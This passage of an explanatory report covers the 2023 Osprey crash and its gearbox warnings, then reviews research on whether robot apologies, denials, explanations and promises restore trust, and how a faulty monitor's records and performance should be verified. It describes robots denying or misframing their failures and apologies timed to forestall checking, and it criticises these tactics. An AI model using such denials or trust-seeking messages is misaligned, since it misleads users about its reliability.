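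| 13:50 | First chip burn | No landing | Acknowledged it and continued |
| 13:51 | Second chip burn, 23 seconds later | No landing | Reviewed the checklist and continued |
| 14:03 | Third chip burn | "Land as soon as practical": extended flight not recommended, but the pilot chooses where and when to land | Continued towards Okinawa, about 300 nautical miles away over open water |
| 14:09 | Fourth chip burn | As above | Continued |
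| 14:18 | Fifth chip burn | As above | Continued |
| 14:21 | Chips caution | "Land as soon as possible": go to the nearest safe landing area, with some discretion over water | Turned towards Yakushima airport, about 60 miles away |
| 14:36 | Chip detector failure | The chips caution still applied | Continued a routine approach |
| 14:39 | Low oil pressure, then drive-shaft failure | | Lost control within seconds |

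The crew was also dealing with other problems. The pilot was commanding the airborne part of a military exercise, and he spent the three minutes after the second advisory coordinating a new route with other participants. Two crew members were trying to get an intelligence receiver working. The aircraft's mission computer had restarted three times that day because of a software glitch, setting off a series of failure messages for equipment such as the GPS receiver. Before the gearbox advisories came, the crew had already worked through a number of messages that did not threaten the flight.

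When the pilot did turn to the advisories, he asked whether anyone had seen a chip burn before. Only he and one other crew member had. The co-pilot suggested using a cockpit display to measure the distance to the nearest airfield, but the pilot preferred an app on his tablet. When searching for airfields, the squadron planned on a runway of at least 4,000 feet, even though the Osprey can land vertically.

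At the third advisory, the nearest suitable airfield, Kanoya Air Base, was about ten miles behind the aircraft, but the crew did not discuss it. The pilot asked them to note the times of the advisories and see whether they were becoming more frequent. This was a reasonable way to look for a worsening fault, but it gave no clear answer. The gap between advisories grew from five minutes to almost ten, and then the chips caution came within three minutes.

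The flight engineer also checked for secondary signs of trouble, such as abnormal oil temperature or pressure. An abnormal reading together with a chips caution would have required the crew to land immediately, in the sea if necessary. He found none, and both readings did in fact stay normal until the aircraft went out of control. In effect, the crew gave the chip detectors little weight and relied on the normal readings from the other instruments.

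Normal readings from those instruments were good evidence against a fault only if a failing gear would usually have changed them. Suppose two independent warnings have put the chance of a fault at 69%, and only one fault in ten affects the oil readings. Normal oil readings would lower that chance only to 67%, so they should provide little reassurance.

After the first chip burn, the aircraft's recording system picked up vibrations associated with a bearing in the part of the gearbox that later failed, but the crew had no way to see this data. Vibration is a different physical measurement from debris in the oil, so the data was much closer to an independent second warning than another chip burn was.

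After the caution, the pilot chose Yakushima without discussing alternatives. The island of Satsuma-Iojima, about 36 nautical miles away, had a runway, and the aircraft could have landed vertically on another island, Kuroshima. Nobody on board called the situation an emergency until an airport officer asked, about 14 minutes after the caution. The pilot then waited for a commercial aircraft to take off.

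While the pilot was waiting, the "chip detector fail" message appeared. He said he was no longer worried, because he assumed that a faulty detector had caused the earlier warnings. If one broken part had produced them all, they would have been weak evidence of a real fault, like the repeated alarms from a chafed cable. The flight engineer reminded him that the chips caution was still showing. About three minutes later, when the aircraft was half a mile from the runway and less than 800 feet up, the gearbox failed and the aircraft rolled into the sea. Engineers later tested the recovered detectors and found that the debris they had detected was real.

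### The dispute over blame

Brigadier General Michael Conley, who led the U.S. Air Force board, found two causes, the failure of the gearbox and the pilot's decision-making. The gearbox most likely began to fail when one of its gears cracked, but later damage destroyed the evidence of why. The pilot chose to continue after the third chip burn and to pass over closer places to land after the caution. Conley also criticised the crew's teamwork because the co-pilot had hinted at his unease several times but never stated it plainly.

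He also found fault with the office that manages the Osprey for all the services that fly it. Over several years, the office had assessed the risk of a failure inside the gearbox as remote or improbable, but also found that such a failure could destroy the aircraft and kill its crew. It did not always pass these findings on to the services, and training on how to respond to gearbox warnings did not change. Conley concluded that this had prevented full awareness of the risk and contributed substantially to the crash.

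Aerossurance argues that his criticisms of the crew suffer from hindsight bias and ignore the effect of this missing information. It adds that the board was conducting a legal investigation, whereas the Air Force keeps its safety investigations from the public. Military.com, which Aerossurance quotes, reported that one of the pilots on Gundam 22 recalled getting more than 100 chip burns in about 15 minutes on an earlier flight, with no other sign of a problem. Pilots also told Military.com that the advisories were so common that they often did not regard them as critical. One airman told investigators that, before the crash, he had not thought gearbox chips could lead to the loss of a rotor so quickly.

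This defence is much stronger for the earlier decision than for the later one. After the third chip burn, the guidance let the pilot decide whether to continue. He had seen many harmless chip burns and, as far as the evidence shows, nobody had given him data on the dangerous ones. Knowing more about the gearbox might well have changed his mind. The later chips caution required him to find the nearest safe place to land, whatever he thought of the gearbox, and he did not look for one closer than Yakushima.

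The withheld data might have mattered because the chance that a warning is true depends on how common the fault is. If the invented fault occurred on one flight in 200 instead of one in 1,000, a single warning from the same monitor would be true about 19% of the time instead of 4.5%. Aerossurance cites a later estimate that impurities in the steel had damaged 20 Osprey gears in 800,000 flying hours, or one every 40,000 hours. To calculate the chance that a chip burn signals a failing gear, we would also need to know how many chip burns are harmless.

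Parts of the problem had been known for years. Aerossurance cites press accounts of the unpublished safety investigation that date similar gear failures back to 2013. The manufacturers sent the programme office a risk assessment on impurities in 2014, but investigators judged that it had not adequately assessed the danger to the type of gear that failed on Gundam 22. WTOP's *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025) traces the manufacturing problem to 2006 and reports that the programme office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, almost four months after the crash.

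### What has changed since the crash

The services grounded their Ospreys until March 2024. Aerossurance reports that Air Force Special Operations Command, which flew Gundam 22, then tightened its guidance to require crews to land as soon as practical after one chip warning and as soon as possible after two. Under this rule, Gundam 22's crew would have had to look for the nearest safe landing place at 13:51, while they were still near Miyazaki airport and more than 48 minutes before the gearbox failed.

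The new rule reduces the risk that crews will ignore a true warning without changing the detector, but they will make more unnecessary landings. If chip burns are as common as pilots have described, mechanics will often find nothing wrong, and crews may trust the warnings even less. A strict rule offers some protection against this as long as crews follow it, because it requires them to land whether or not they believe the warning.

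In November 2024, the crew of another CV-22 made a precautionary landing in New Mexico. An engine shut down and a gearbox casing ruptured shortly before touchdown, but nobody was hurt. Aerossurance cites an assessment that the failure could have been catastrophic.

The following month, the Navy's air systems command, which oversees the Osprey programme, began treating gearboxes differently according to their age. Engineers believe that the weakness in the metal tends to appear early, so a gearbox that has flown a certain number of hours is less likely to have it. By the same reasoning, a chip burn is stronger evidence of a failing gear in a new gearbox than in one that has run for years, provided that harmless chip burns are equally common in both.

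A more lasting remedy is better steel. Dougherty and Walsh (2026), two senior officers responsible for the aircraft, told Congress in *V-22 Program Update* that improved gearboxes had begun to reach the fleet in January 2026. The new gears are made from steel that is melted three times to remove impurities. Aerossurance reports that this is expected to cut impurities by 85%, which would still not bring the predicted failure rate below one per million flying hours. According to WTOP, the military may not finish fixing the aircraft's two main mechanical problems, one of which is the gears, until 2033 and 2034.

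The Navy's December 2025 review of the Osprey also recommended a new system for monitoring gearbox vibration, called the Osprey Drive System Safety and Health Information system, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. If it displays its results during flight, crews will be able to compare a chip warning with a second, largely independent measurement, which the crew of Gundam 22 could not do. But the new system will also have its own warning threshold and false alarms. If crews have to land whenever either system gives a warning, they will miss fewer faults but make more unnecessary landings than with chip detectors alone. Landing only when both give a warning will have the opposite effect.

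The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its own review, *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), in the same month. GAO found that the rates of serious accidents in 2023 and 2024 were between 36% and 88% above each service's average for the previous eight years. According to Moldafsky's testimony to Congress on GAO's behalf, *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), the Air Force's rate had risen from about 51 to 89 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, and the Marine Corps' rate from about 9 to 14. Of the 242 causes that the services reported, 138 were human errors during operations and 73 were failures of parts or systems. Defence officials told GAO that accidents often involve both, as the loss of Gundam 22 did.

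Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, objects to GAO's framing, arguing that the aircraft's long-run record is near the middle for US military aviation. He says the real outliers are rising accident rates across several fleets, which he blames on scarce resources, eroded training and overstretched maintenance. GAO's figures give some support to his view of the Osprey's record in the Marine Corps, which owns most of the aircraft. The Marine Corps version was among the ten worst of 21 naval aircraft types in nine years out of ten, which could be close to the middle. But the Air Force version had the highest accident rate of 37 types in five of the nine years GAO compared, which contradicts his view.

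GAO also found that 34 of the 79 risk assessments the programme office had identified since 2010 were still open or under observation in June 2025. Six of the 34 concerned general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

Crews in different services had few formal ways to learn from one another. They held no joint conference on the aircraft and its emergency procedures between 2020 and May 2025. Alert 5's *Lawmakers grill military leaders at V-22 hearing* reports that, at the hearing where Moldafsky testified, Representative Joe Courtney described pilots who were confident in the aircraft but worried about unknown risks. Their attitude seems well calibrated, since crews had learned about the gearbox from a crash.

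Dougherty and Walsh told the same hearing that the services had completed 24 of the Navy review's 32 recommendations and were carrying out all of GAO's. They had also set up a forum for senior leaders from the three services to oversee the aircraft's safety. In July 2026, however, GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open, including one for a process to share safety information with every unit that flies the Osprey.

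## Do apologies, explanations and promises restore trust?

After the gearbox seizes, the easiest thing to change is the text on the monitor's screen. A new sensor might take months to design and fit, but a programmer can add an apology in an afternoon. Many experiments have tested whether such messages restore trust, usually with a robot that fails at a shared task and then says something about it. A robot feels no regret, so these experiments test what its designers can achieve by making it talk like a person who has let somebody down.

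### What each message should do in theory

Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, examine four strategies from research on people: apology, denial, explanation and promise. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.) Some experiments add compensation. In the vehicle, the messages might look like this:

| Strategy | What the monitor might display | How it should raise trust |
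|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | "Sorry. I reported this gearbox fit and I was wrong." | The crew sees responsibility and regret, and forgives |
| **Explanation** | "The gearbox sensor was loose, so I had no vibration reading." | The crew learns what went wrong and when it might happen again |
| **Promise** | "This will not happen again." | The crew expects better performance in future |
| **Denial** | "The gearbox was sound when I checked it." | The crew gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt |
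| **Compensation** | "A replacement vehicle is on its way." | The crew loses less from the failure |

According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), researchers believe that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing the user. Forgiveness changes how a crew feels about the last failure, but an apology alone gives the crew nothing to check before the next drive. If an explanation identifies the loose sensor, the crew can check its mounting.

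Real apologies often combine several strategies. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, lists six parts an apology can have, taken from research on people: regret, an explanation, acceptance of responsibility, a promise not to do it again, an offer to put things right, and a request for forgiveness. Two experiments on apologies may therefore test quite different messages.

In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues found that an apology restored trust best when it contained both an explanation and an expression of regret. In their experiment, a robotic agent in a game like a first-person shooter failed to detect an approaching enemy, then apologised with one of these or both.

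The case for denial also comes from research on people. *I Don't Believe You*, by Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, describes a 2004 experiment by Kim and others in which participants played hiring managers and watched a recorded job interview with an accountant. The accountant was accused of filing a client's taxes incorrectly, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation was ignorance, but more after a denial if it was deliberate wrongdoing.

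Sebo and colleagues explain this by how people weigh evidence. When people judge ability, they give successes more weight than failures, so a mathematician who has produced one brilliant proof is still thought able after an arithmetic mistake. Failures count for more when people judge honesty, and they remember the one exam on which a student cheated and forget the many on which she didn't. Because an apology admits the act, it damages trust only a little after a mistake but a great deal after a betrayal.

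### How large is the effect?

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which statistically combined the results of 22 earlier studies with 3,763 participants. The meta-analysis compared each repair strategy with no repair. This comparison is essential because trust tends to recover gradually once a machine is working again, and without it researchers might credit an apology with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

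Repair strategies had a small but statistically significant effect on trust, and apologies and explanations were the most effective. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful", and that researchers needed to change direction.

Psychologists commonly define a small effect as about a fifth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, about 58 in 100 people who received a repair message would trust the robot more than the average person who received none, compared with 50 in 100 if the messages did nothing. If an army added an apology to its monitors, most crews would therefore trust the system about as much as they would have without it.

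A small average effect could mean that messages do very little everywhere, or that they help after some failures and do harm after others. Esterwood and Robert found that some strategies worked better than others, and individual experiments suggest that the type of failure matters too.

### Apologising and denying

Sebo and colleagues had 82 people, with an average age of about 21, play ten one-minute rounds of a competitive tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players scored points by shooting asteroids. They occasionally received a power-up that could either blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but it broke that promise during the round.

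Echo then said either that it had hit the wrong button, which made the act look like incompetence, or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made it look deliberate. After the round it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round the participant received a power-up and could retaliate by freezing Echo, but this gained participants only 58 points on average, compared with 90 for blasting the asteroids.

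| What Echo said | Participants who froze Echo at the first chance |
|---|---|
| Mistake, then apology | 14% |
| Mistake, then denial | 29% |
| Deliberate, then apology | 30% |
| Deliberate, then denial | 60% |

The questionnaires after the game favoured apology less clearly. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in Echo at 3.5 when it had apologised for a mistake and 2.7 when it had denied one. After the deliberate act, trust was slightly higher with a denial than with an apology, which would match the accountant experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the highest rating was below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

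Although the apology for the deliberate act was honest, participants who heard it also agreed most strongly that Echo had lied to them, at 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for those who heard Echo deny the same act. This may be because the apology confirmed that Echo had knowingly broken its promise, while the denial left open the possibility of a malfunction.

Sebo and colleagues suggest that participants retaliated as an immediate reaction, while their questionnaire answers were more considered. By the second and third power-ups, participants who had seen the deliberate act were no longer significantly more likely to freeze Echo than those who had seen the mistake.

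Other research gives little support to denial. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, whether the robot had been incompetent or had acted without integrity. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame led to more trust than denials, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. Denial is also easy to disprove after a breakdown, because the crew can see that the vehicle will not move.

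### Explaining an error or a choice

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) tested whether an explanation restores trust equally well after an error of assessment and after a choice the user rejects.

Forty-four students, most of them Dutch, played scouts on two simulated military missions. They had to inspect an area as thoroughly and quickly as possible while following a partner that could detect explosives. For half the students the partner looked like a human soldier, and for the other half like a four-legged robot. A researcher in the next room controlled it in both cases. The partner first guided the student safely round an explosive, but later another exploded harmlessly a few metres ahead.

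The partner then explained what had happened. On one mission, it said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it acknowledged that the student had been in danger. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity three times, on a scale from 1 to 5.

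| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| **Choice** | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the partner blamed its sensor, students thought almost as well of its motives as they had at the start, but their rating of its ability recovered less than half of what it had lost. After the partner said it had chosen speed, perceived benevolence fell even further, even though the students' own orders had told them to be quick. The results were similar for the human and the robot, which suggests that people can object to a machine's priorities as well as its mistakes.

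Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. That would not account for the difference between the two explanations, because students walked on after both. Students also liked the partner less when it had chosen the risk, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

Pak and Rovira (2023), in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, describe an experiment by Lyons and others in which people watched videos of a robot behaving unexpectedly. A detailed explanation of the behaviour repaired trust, but a statement that the behaviour matched the mission's goals did not.

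However, the fall in perceived benevolence should not count as a failure of the explanation, because the students had correctly learned that the partner would accept some danger to them to save time. Similarly, a crew that learns that its monitor accepts more risk on urgent missions has good reason to trust it less on those missions. Kox and colleagues also argue that explanations can improve calibration by revealing a partner's limits and priorities.

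Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should accept the blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* concludes that an apology that accepts responsibility is fairly dependable across different kinds of failure. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors and the least effective admitted a lapse of integrity. Both results make some sense, because accepting blame suggests that someone will act on the problem, while blaming an outside cause, such as a stone that cut a cable, suggests that nothing was wrong with the monitor. The crew needs the true account, because each leads to a different repair.

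### Repeated failures and broken promises

University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 participants worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or made a promise. By the third mistake, none of these four strategies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes.

That comparison overstates the result. An experiment with three violations cannot show that the third is a special limit, and trust that does not fully recover may still recover in part. *When Robots Say No* raises another possibility, that studies in which a robot keeps failing leave too little time to repair trust before the next failure.

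Guo and Yang's model of trust may help explain why words might achieve so little after several failures. In the earlier invented example, three failures in a row would reduce the crew's trust from 0.80 to 0.36, and restoring it would take 48 successes. The model doesn't include messages, but if we assume an apology counts as much as one successful drive, it would raise trust only to 0.39. An apology would have to count as much as many successful drives to make much difference.

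Promises can also lower trust if people find out they were broken. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after it used simpler repair strategies.

How risky a promise is depends on how often the system fails and how long users remember. Suppose again that the monitor's "fit" reports are right 99 times in 100 and the crew drives every day. If the monitor displays "this will not happen again", it has about a 25% chance of breaking that promise within 29 days and a 97% chance of breaking it within a year:

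1 − 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.25

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.97

Suppose also that a promise raises trust by 5 points more than an apology would, but lowers it by an extra 20 points if the monitor breaks the promise. The promise does more harm than good once the chance of breaking it exceeds 5/20, or 25%, so even this very reliable monitor would regain little trust by promising perfection for more than a month. A narrower promise is safer. For example, the maintenance unit could promise to replace the loose sensor by Friday, which is within its control and easy for the crew to check.

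### Compensation

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence. In an online experiment, people worked with a robot that repeatedly either performed poorly or acted immorally. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. Immoral behavior reduced moral trust and willingness to collaborate more than poor performance did. In Nagy's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment, participants played a search game with the robot as their teammate.

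These results agree with research on people. Sebo and colleagues cite evidence that apologies have more positive effects when they come with more substantial amends. One reason may be that compensating someone means giving something up, which an apology does not require. But a search game suits compensation unusually well, because a robot can in principle give back whatever a player loses. When a failure leaves a crew on an exposed road overnight, nobody can give them back that night or replace anyone who died there.

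Compensation may also increase reliance without changing anyone's opinion of the machine. Suppose a crew loses 1 unit by leaving a sound vehicle behind and 50 by being stranded overnight. The crew should drive only if the chance of a breakdown is below 2%. If the army guarantees recovery within an hour, the loss from a breakdown might fall to 10 units, and the crew could then reasonably accept a risk of up to 10%. It would be right to act on more of the monitor's "fit" reports even if it thought the monitor no more accurate than before. A researcher who only counted how often the crew followed the monitor could mistake this for restored trust.

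### Why do results differ?

Pak and Rovira think that research on trust repair has lacked a theory. They treat a repair message as an attempt at persuasion and apply the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known account of how people change their minds. The model describes two routes. On the central route, people think through a message that contains real information. On the peripheral route, they accept a message without examining it, perhaps because it sounds sincere.

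A detailed explanation usually suits the central route and a bare apology the peripheral route, but the route also depends on the listener. Pak and Rovira imagine a self-driving car that swerves around a pothole and apologises without giving a reason. A passenger who saw the pothole can work out why the car swerved, and so may be persuaded by the central route despite the bare apology.

They predict that trust restored by the central route will last longer and grow stronger with repeated messages. Restoring it this way should also take more attention, so a heavy workload will interfere. Trust restored by the peripheral route should fade quickly and weaken with repeated messages, but distraction should interfere less. For the vehicle crew, this would mean that a full explanation is best read in the yard, since a driver under fire could take in little more than a brief apology.

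Pak and Rovira use these ideas to reinterpret an online experiment on a simulated evacuation, published in 2015 by Robinette, Howard and Wagner. An apology or promise straight after the robot's failure had no effect, but apologies, promises and explanations all worked when they came later. Pak and Rovira suggest that the early apologies and promises did restore trust, but that the effect had worn off before the researchers measured trust at the end of the experiment.

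Workload may explain another disagreement. When Kohn and others showed people videos of a faulty self-driving car in 2018, only one of ten strategies, a simple apology, clearly restored trust. In a driving task by Xu and Howard (2022), an emotional apology seemed to do better than an explanation, although the differences were not significant. Pak and Rovira point out that the participants in the driving task had to drive manually part of the time, which left them less attention for an explanation.

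This account is useful, but it risks fitting any result. The explanation in the 2018 experiment failed even though the participants were only watching videos and Pak and Rovira rated the explanation as rich in information. They suggest that it may not have described the failure in enough detail. If a message is judged informative or not by whether it works, no result could contradict the theory. Pak and Rovira acknowledge that their conclusions about past studies are highly speculative.

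Pak and Rovira's prediction that repetition strengthens central-route repair also seems to conflict with *WSM-Aware HRI*, which reports that explanations, like apologies and promises, lose their ability to restore trust as violations accumulate. Pak and Rovira could reply that each new explanation in such experiments comes with a new failure, whose effect outweighs the explanation's. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to repeat an explanation without repeating the failure.

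A system can also explain itself during a violation, which reviews of apologies and promises made afterwards don't cover. In *When Robots Say No*, the robot does this, and the timing is meant to make trust easier to restore. The equivalent in the vehicle would be a monitor that does not certify the gearbox and immediately reports that it has no vibration reading.

People also respond differently to attempts to repair trust. *Would You Trust Me Now?* found that people who are generally trusting were more receptive to apologies. In the game with Echo, 20 of the 82 participants felt that they had promised in return not to freeze the robot. Of these, 90% never froze it, even after Echo broke its own promise, compared with 52% of the others. Sebo and colleagues think that the first group may have been more trusting by nature. How human-like a robot looks also often affects which messages work,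 according to the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof. Can we trust them again?* (2021). A vehicle monitor, with no face or voice, may not benefit from strategies that depend on seeming human.

### Trust that the system has not earned

If a message did restore trust easily, that would not always be desirable. A monitor that missed a worn gearbox may be just as likely to miss the next one after someone writes an apology for it. If the apology makes the crew trust the monitor more, it moves them towards misuse.

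Kox and colleagues may have found an example. When the partner blamed its weak sensor, students' rating of its ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0, although nobody had improved the sensor. Kox and colleagues had expected such an admission to hinder the recovery of trust. They suggest that the students may have taken it as a sign that the partner could recognise its mistakes and learn from them. Some students also seemed to regard the sensor as separate from the partner. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect", as if it had judged well with bad information.

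It may be fair to blame the sensor rather than a human scout, who can borrow a better one. A crew that relies on a monitor relies on its sensors too, and will be stranded whichever part fails. Learning about a fault can justify trusting a machine more, but only if the explanation helps people avoid the fault. "The sensor cannot read this gearbox below minus ten degrees" would help a crew decide when to inspect by hand. "The sensor was too weak" would help only if the crew also knew which faults are too faint to detect.

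A message justifies more trust only if a system that is still faulty would be less likely to display it. Suppose that mechanics have worked on the monitor and the crew thinks there is a 50% chance that they fixed it. If the software displays "fault resolved" after every visit to the workshop, the chance is still 50% after the crew reads the message. If it displays the message after 95% of successful repairs and only 20% of unsuccessful ones, the chance rises to about 83%:

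(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

By this standard, even an eloquent automatic apology should hardly affect the crew's trust in the monitor's accuracy. An army could connect a language model to the monitor to write a contrite, specific message after every breakdown, without changing the program that judges gearboxes.

People seem to make this distinction to some extent. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants rated a robot before and after a scripted failure, and again after it apologised. After the apology, trust in how it communicated recovered strongly, but trust in its competence recovered only partly, and trust in its decision-making only modestly. The paper concludes that an apology is not enough where credibility depends on the work itself. It suggests showing users evidence they can check themselves, such as a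 photograph of the workspace and a confidence score.

In the simulated evacuation, apologies and promises worked when they came late, close to when the researchers measured trust. If Pak and Rovira are right that such effects fade quickly, a designer who wants people to comply would have a reason to display the apology just before they must decide, when they have the least time to check whether the system deserves their trust.

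Denials and false explanations are worse because they work only while people believe them. Sebo and colleagues note that, between people, a denial later exposed as a lie leaves less trust than an apology would have. They also warn against presenting a robot's deliberate choice as a mistake, or the reverse, because this misleads people about what the robot can do and what it is for.

Kox and colleagues found that people forgave the error much more readily than the choice. An organisation whose rule had accepted a one-in-ten risk of breakdown would therefore have a reason to blame a sensor. The crew would then expect a new sensor to solve the problem, but the same rule would send the system out again.

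An honest explanation may therefore reduce trust, and sometimes it should. For example, the findings that Osprey crews never received would have given the crew of Gundam 22 better reason to doubt the gearbox. The University of Michigan researchers conclude that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain trust in its ability to do it. Otherwise, users who believe the repair message are likely to be disappointed again.

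### From the laboratory to the road

Little of this research involved real danger, which Kox and colleagues suggest may be one reason their students judged the robot and the human alike. On a real mission, a human scout could die along with the soldiers who follow. A robot would not face that risk, so people might judge its choices more harshly.

The limited evidence on severity suggests that words restore less trust when more is at stake. Sebo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robot that justified its failure regained trust when the consequences were less severe. If this holds in the field, repair messages will help least after the failures that damage trust most. For example, a crew might accept an explanation for a breakdown in the yard but reject the same explanation for a breakdown under fire.

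The timescale also differs. Each of Kox and colleagues' missions lasted about 12 minutes, and the students rated their partner soon after it had explained itself. A vehicle crew may read an explanation and not have to act on a doubtful report until the following month. A laboratory study could find a large effect even if it fades within an hour. Even within the game with Echo, differences in retaliation did not last beyond the first opportunity to retaliate.

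In most of these experiments, the robot was also the participant's main source of information about the failure. A crew can ask the mechanic who opened the gearbox and talk to other crews whose monitors failed in the same way. This should make crews harder to mislead, but a false denial can also destroy trust across a whole unit once one mechanic finds the worn gear.

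## What evidence should a system give before users rely on it again?

Before the crew relies on another "fit" report from the monitor, they need to know why the last one was wrong, whether anyone has fixed the cause, and how well the repaired monitor performs. An apology does not repair the monitor, and an explanation can only pass on this information once someone has produced it.

### Repairing the monitor and its records

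Suppose the gearbox sensor had worked loose. The table shows the steps the maintenance unit could take and what each would give the crew that an apology would not.

| Step | What the unit does | What the crew gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Preserve the record** | Copies the sensor readings, software version and driving conditions before anyone restarts the monitor | An account that does not depend on memory |
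| **Find the cause** | Discovers the loose sensor | An idea of when the monitor might fail again |
| **Find related reports** | Searches the fleet's records for the same flat vibration signal | A list of the other "fit" reports to doubt |
| **Correct them** | Changes those reports to "unknown" and inspects the vehicles | A warning before another vehicle breaks down |
| **Fix the fault** | Fits a stronger mounting, and reprograms the monitor to withhold "fit" when it has no vibration reading | A monitor that works differently |
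| **Test the fix** | Loosens a sensor on purpose and checks the result | Evidence that the change works |
| **State what remains uncertain** | Reports that nobody has tested the new mounting in freezing weather | A reason to inspect by hand on cold mornings |

All the later steps depend on the record of the system's decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes what this record might contain for a monitor that allows or blocks each manoeuvre a self-driving car plans. Ideally, engineers would log every decision with the software version, the driving conditions and the sensor data needed to judge it later.

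It is harder to judge whether a monitor made the right decision when its action changes the outcome. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the braking, but the result depends on their model. Mechanics who replace a gearbox after a warning can check the warning more easily by opening the old gearbox.

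*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes failures of perception, reasoning and selection. A loose sensor on the monitor would be a failure of perception. If the sensor worked but the software blamed the vibration on a rough road, the failure was in reasoning. If the software identified the wear but reported the vehicle fit because a rule allowed the risk, the failure was in selection. The crew sees the same "fit" report in each case, so engineers need records of the steps in between to find the cause.

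Sparrow and colleagues apply this to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, writing before investigators had finished. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object such as a plastic bag, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger but left the braking to the human driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. A better camera might help if the car mistook her for an object, but not if it was designed to leave the braking to the driver.

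Some causes of failure can't be fully fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects moving targets. If it misses fast targets, something is probably broken. With slow targets, engineers have to trade misses against false alarms, and a stationary target may look exactly like its background. Similarly, if gearbox wear is too faint for the monitor's sensor to detect, no software update will help, and the crew should keep inspecting the gearbox by hand.

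The search for related reports matters because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. For example, twelve vehicles might have received 900 "fit" reports, 40 of them with a flat vibration signal. A loose sensor would be a reason to withdraw only those 40, but an error in the shared software would put all 900 in doubt.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend tracing both the causes and the effects of a failure. One effect of the 40 reports might be a service schedule that treats those vehicles as sound. Larwood and colleagues also suggest asking whether errors follow a persistent pattern and whether a tiny change in the input can reverse the output. They illustrate their method with an imaginary air traffic control system and do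 not test it on users.

### How many successes are enough?

After the repair, the crew will want to see the monitor get things right. Count each "fit" report followed by a drive as one trial, and a breakdown as a failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p*, we need enough trials to bring this probability down to 5%:

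(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials. The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *p*) is negative:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Highest failure rate to be ruled in | Trials needed without a failure | Time for twelve vehicles, each driven once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 days |
| 1% | 299 | 25 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 days |

For a small failure rate *p*, the number of failure-free trials needed is close to 3 divided by *p*. If the unit decides in advance to tolerate one failure, it needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1% claim.

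The 95% means that a monitor with a failure rate above 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. It does not mean that 95% of the monitors that pass are good enough, since that also depends on how many bad ones the army tests.

The crew should also ask how many of the trials involved worn gearboxes, because only those show how often the monitor misses one. If gearboxes fail on only one drive in 1,000, a monitor that has no sensor and reports every vehicle fit has a 74% chance of passing 299 trials. Waiting for 299 worn gearboxes to turn up would take about 299,000 drives, so the unit has to test the monitor on gearboxes it already knows are worn.

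### Why a clean run can mislead

The formula is valid only if the trials represent the conditions in which the crew will use the monitor. If one drive in 50 starts on a freezing morning, 299 drives will include about six such starts. Six successes rule out only failure rates above 39%, so the monitor could still fail on a third of freezing mornings.

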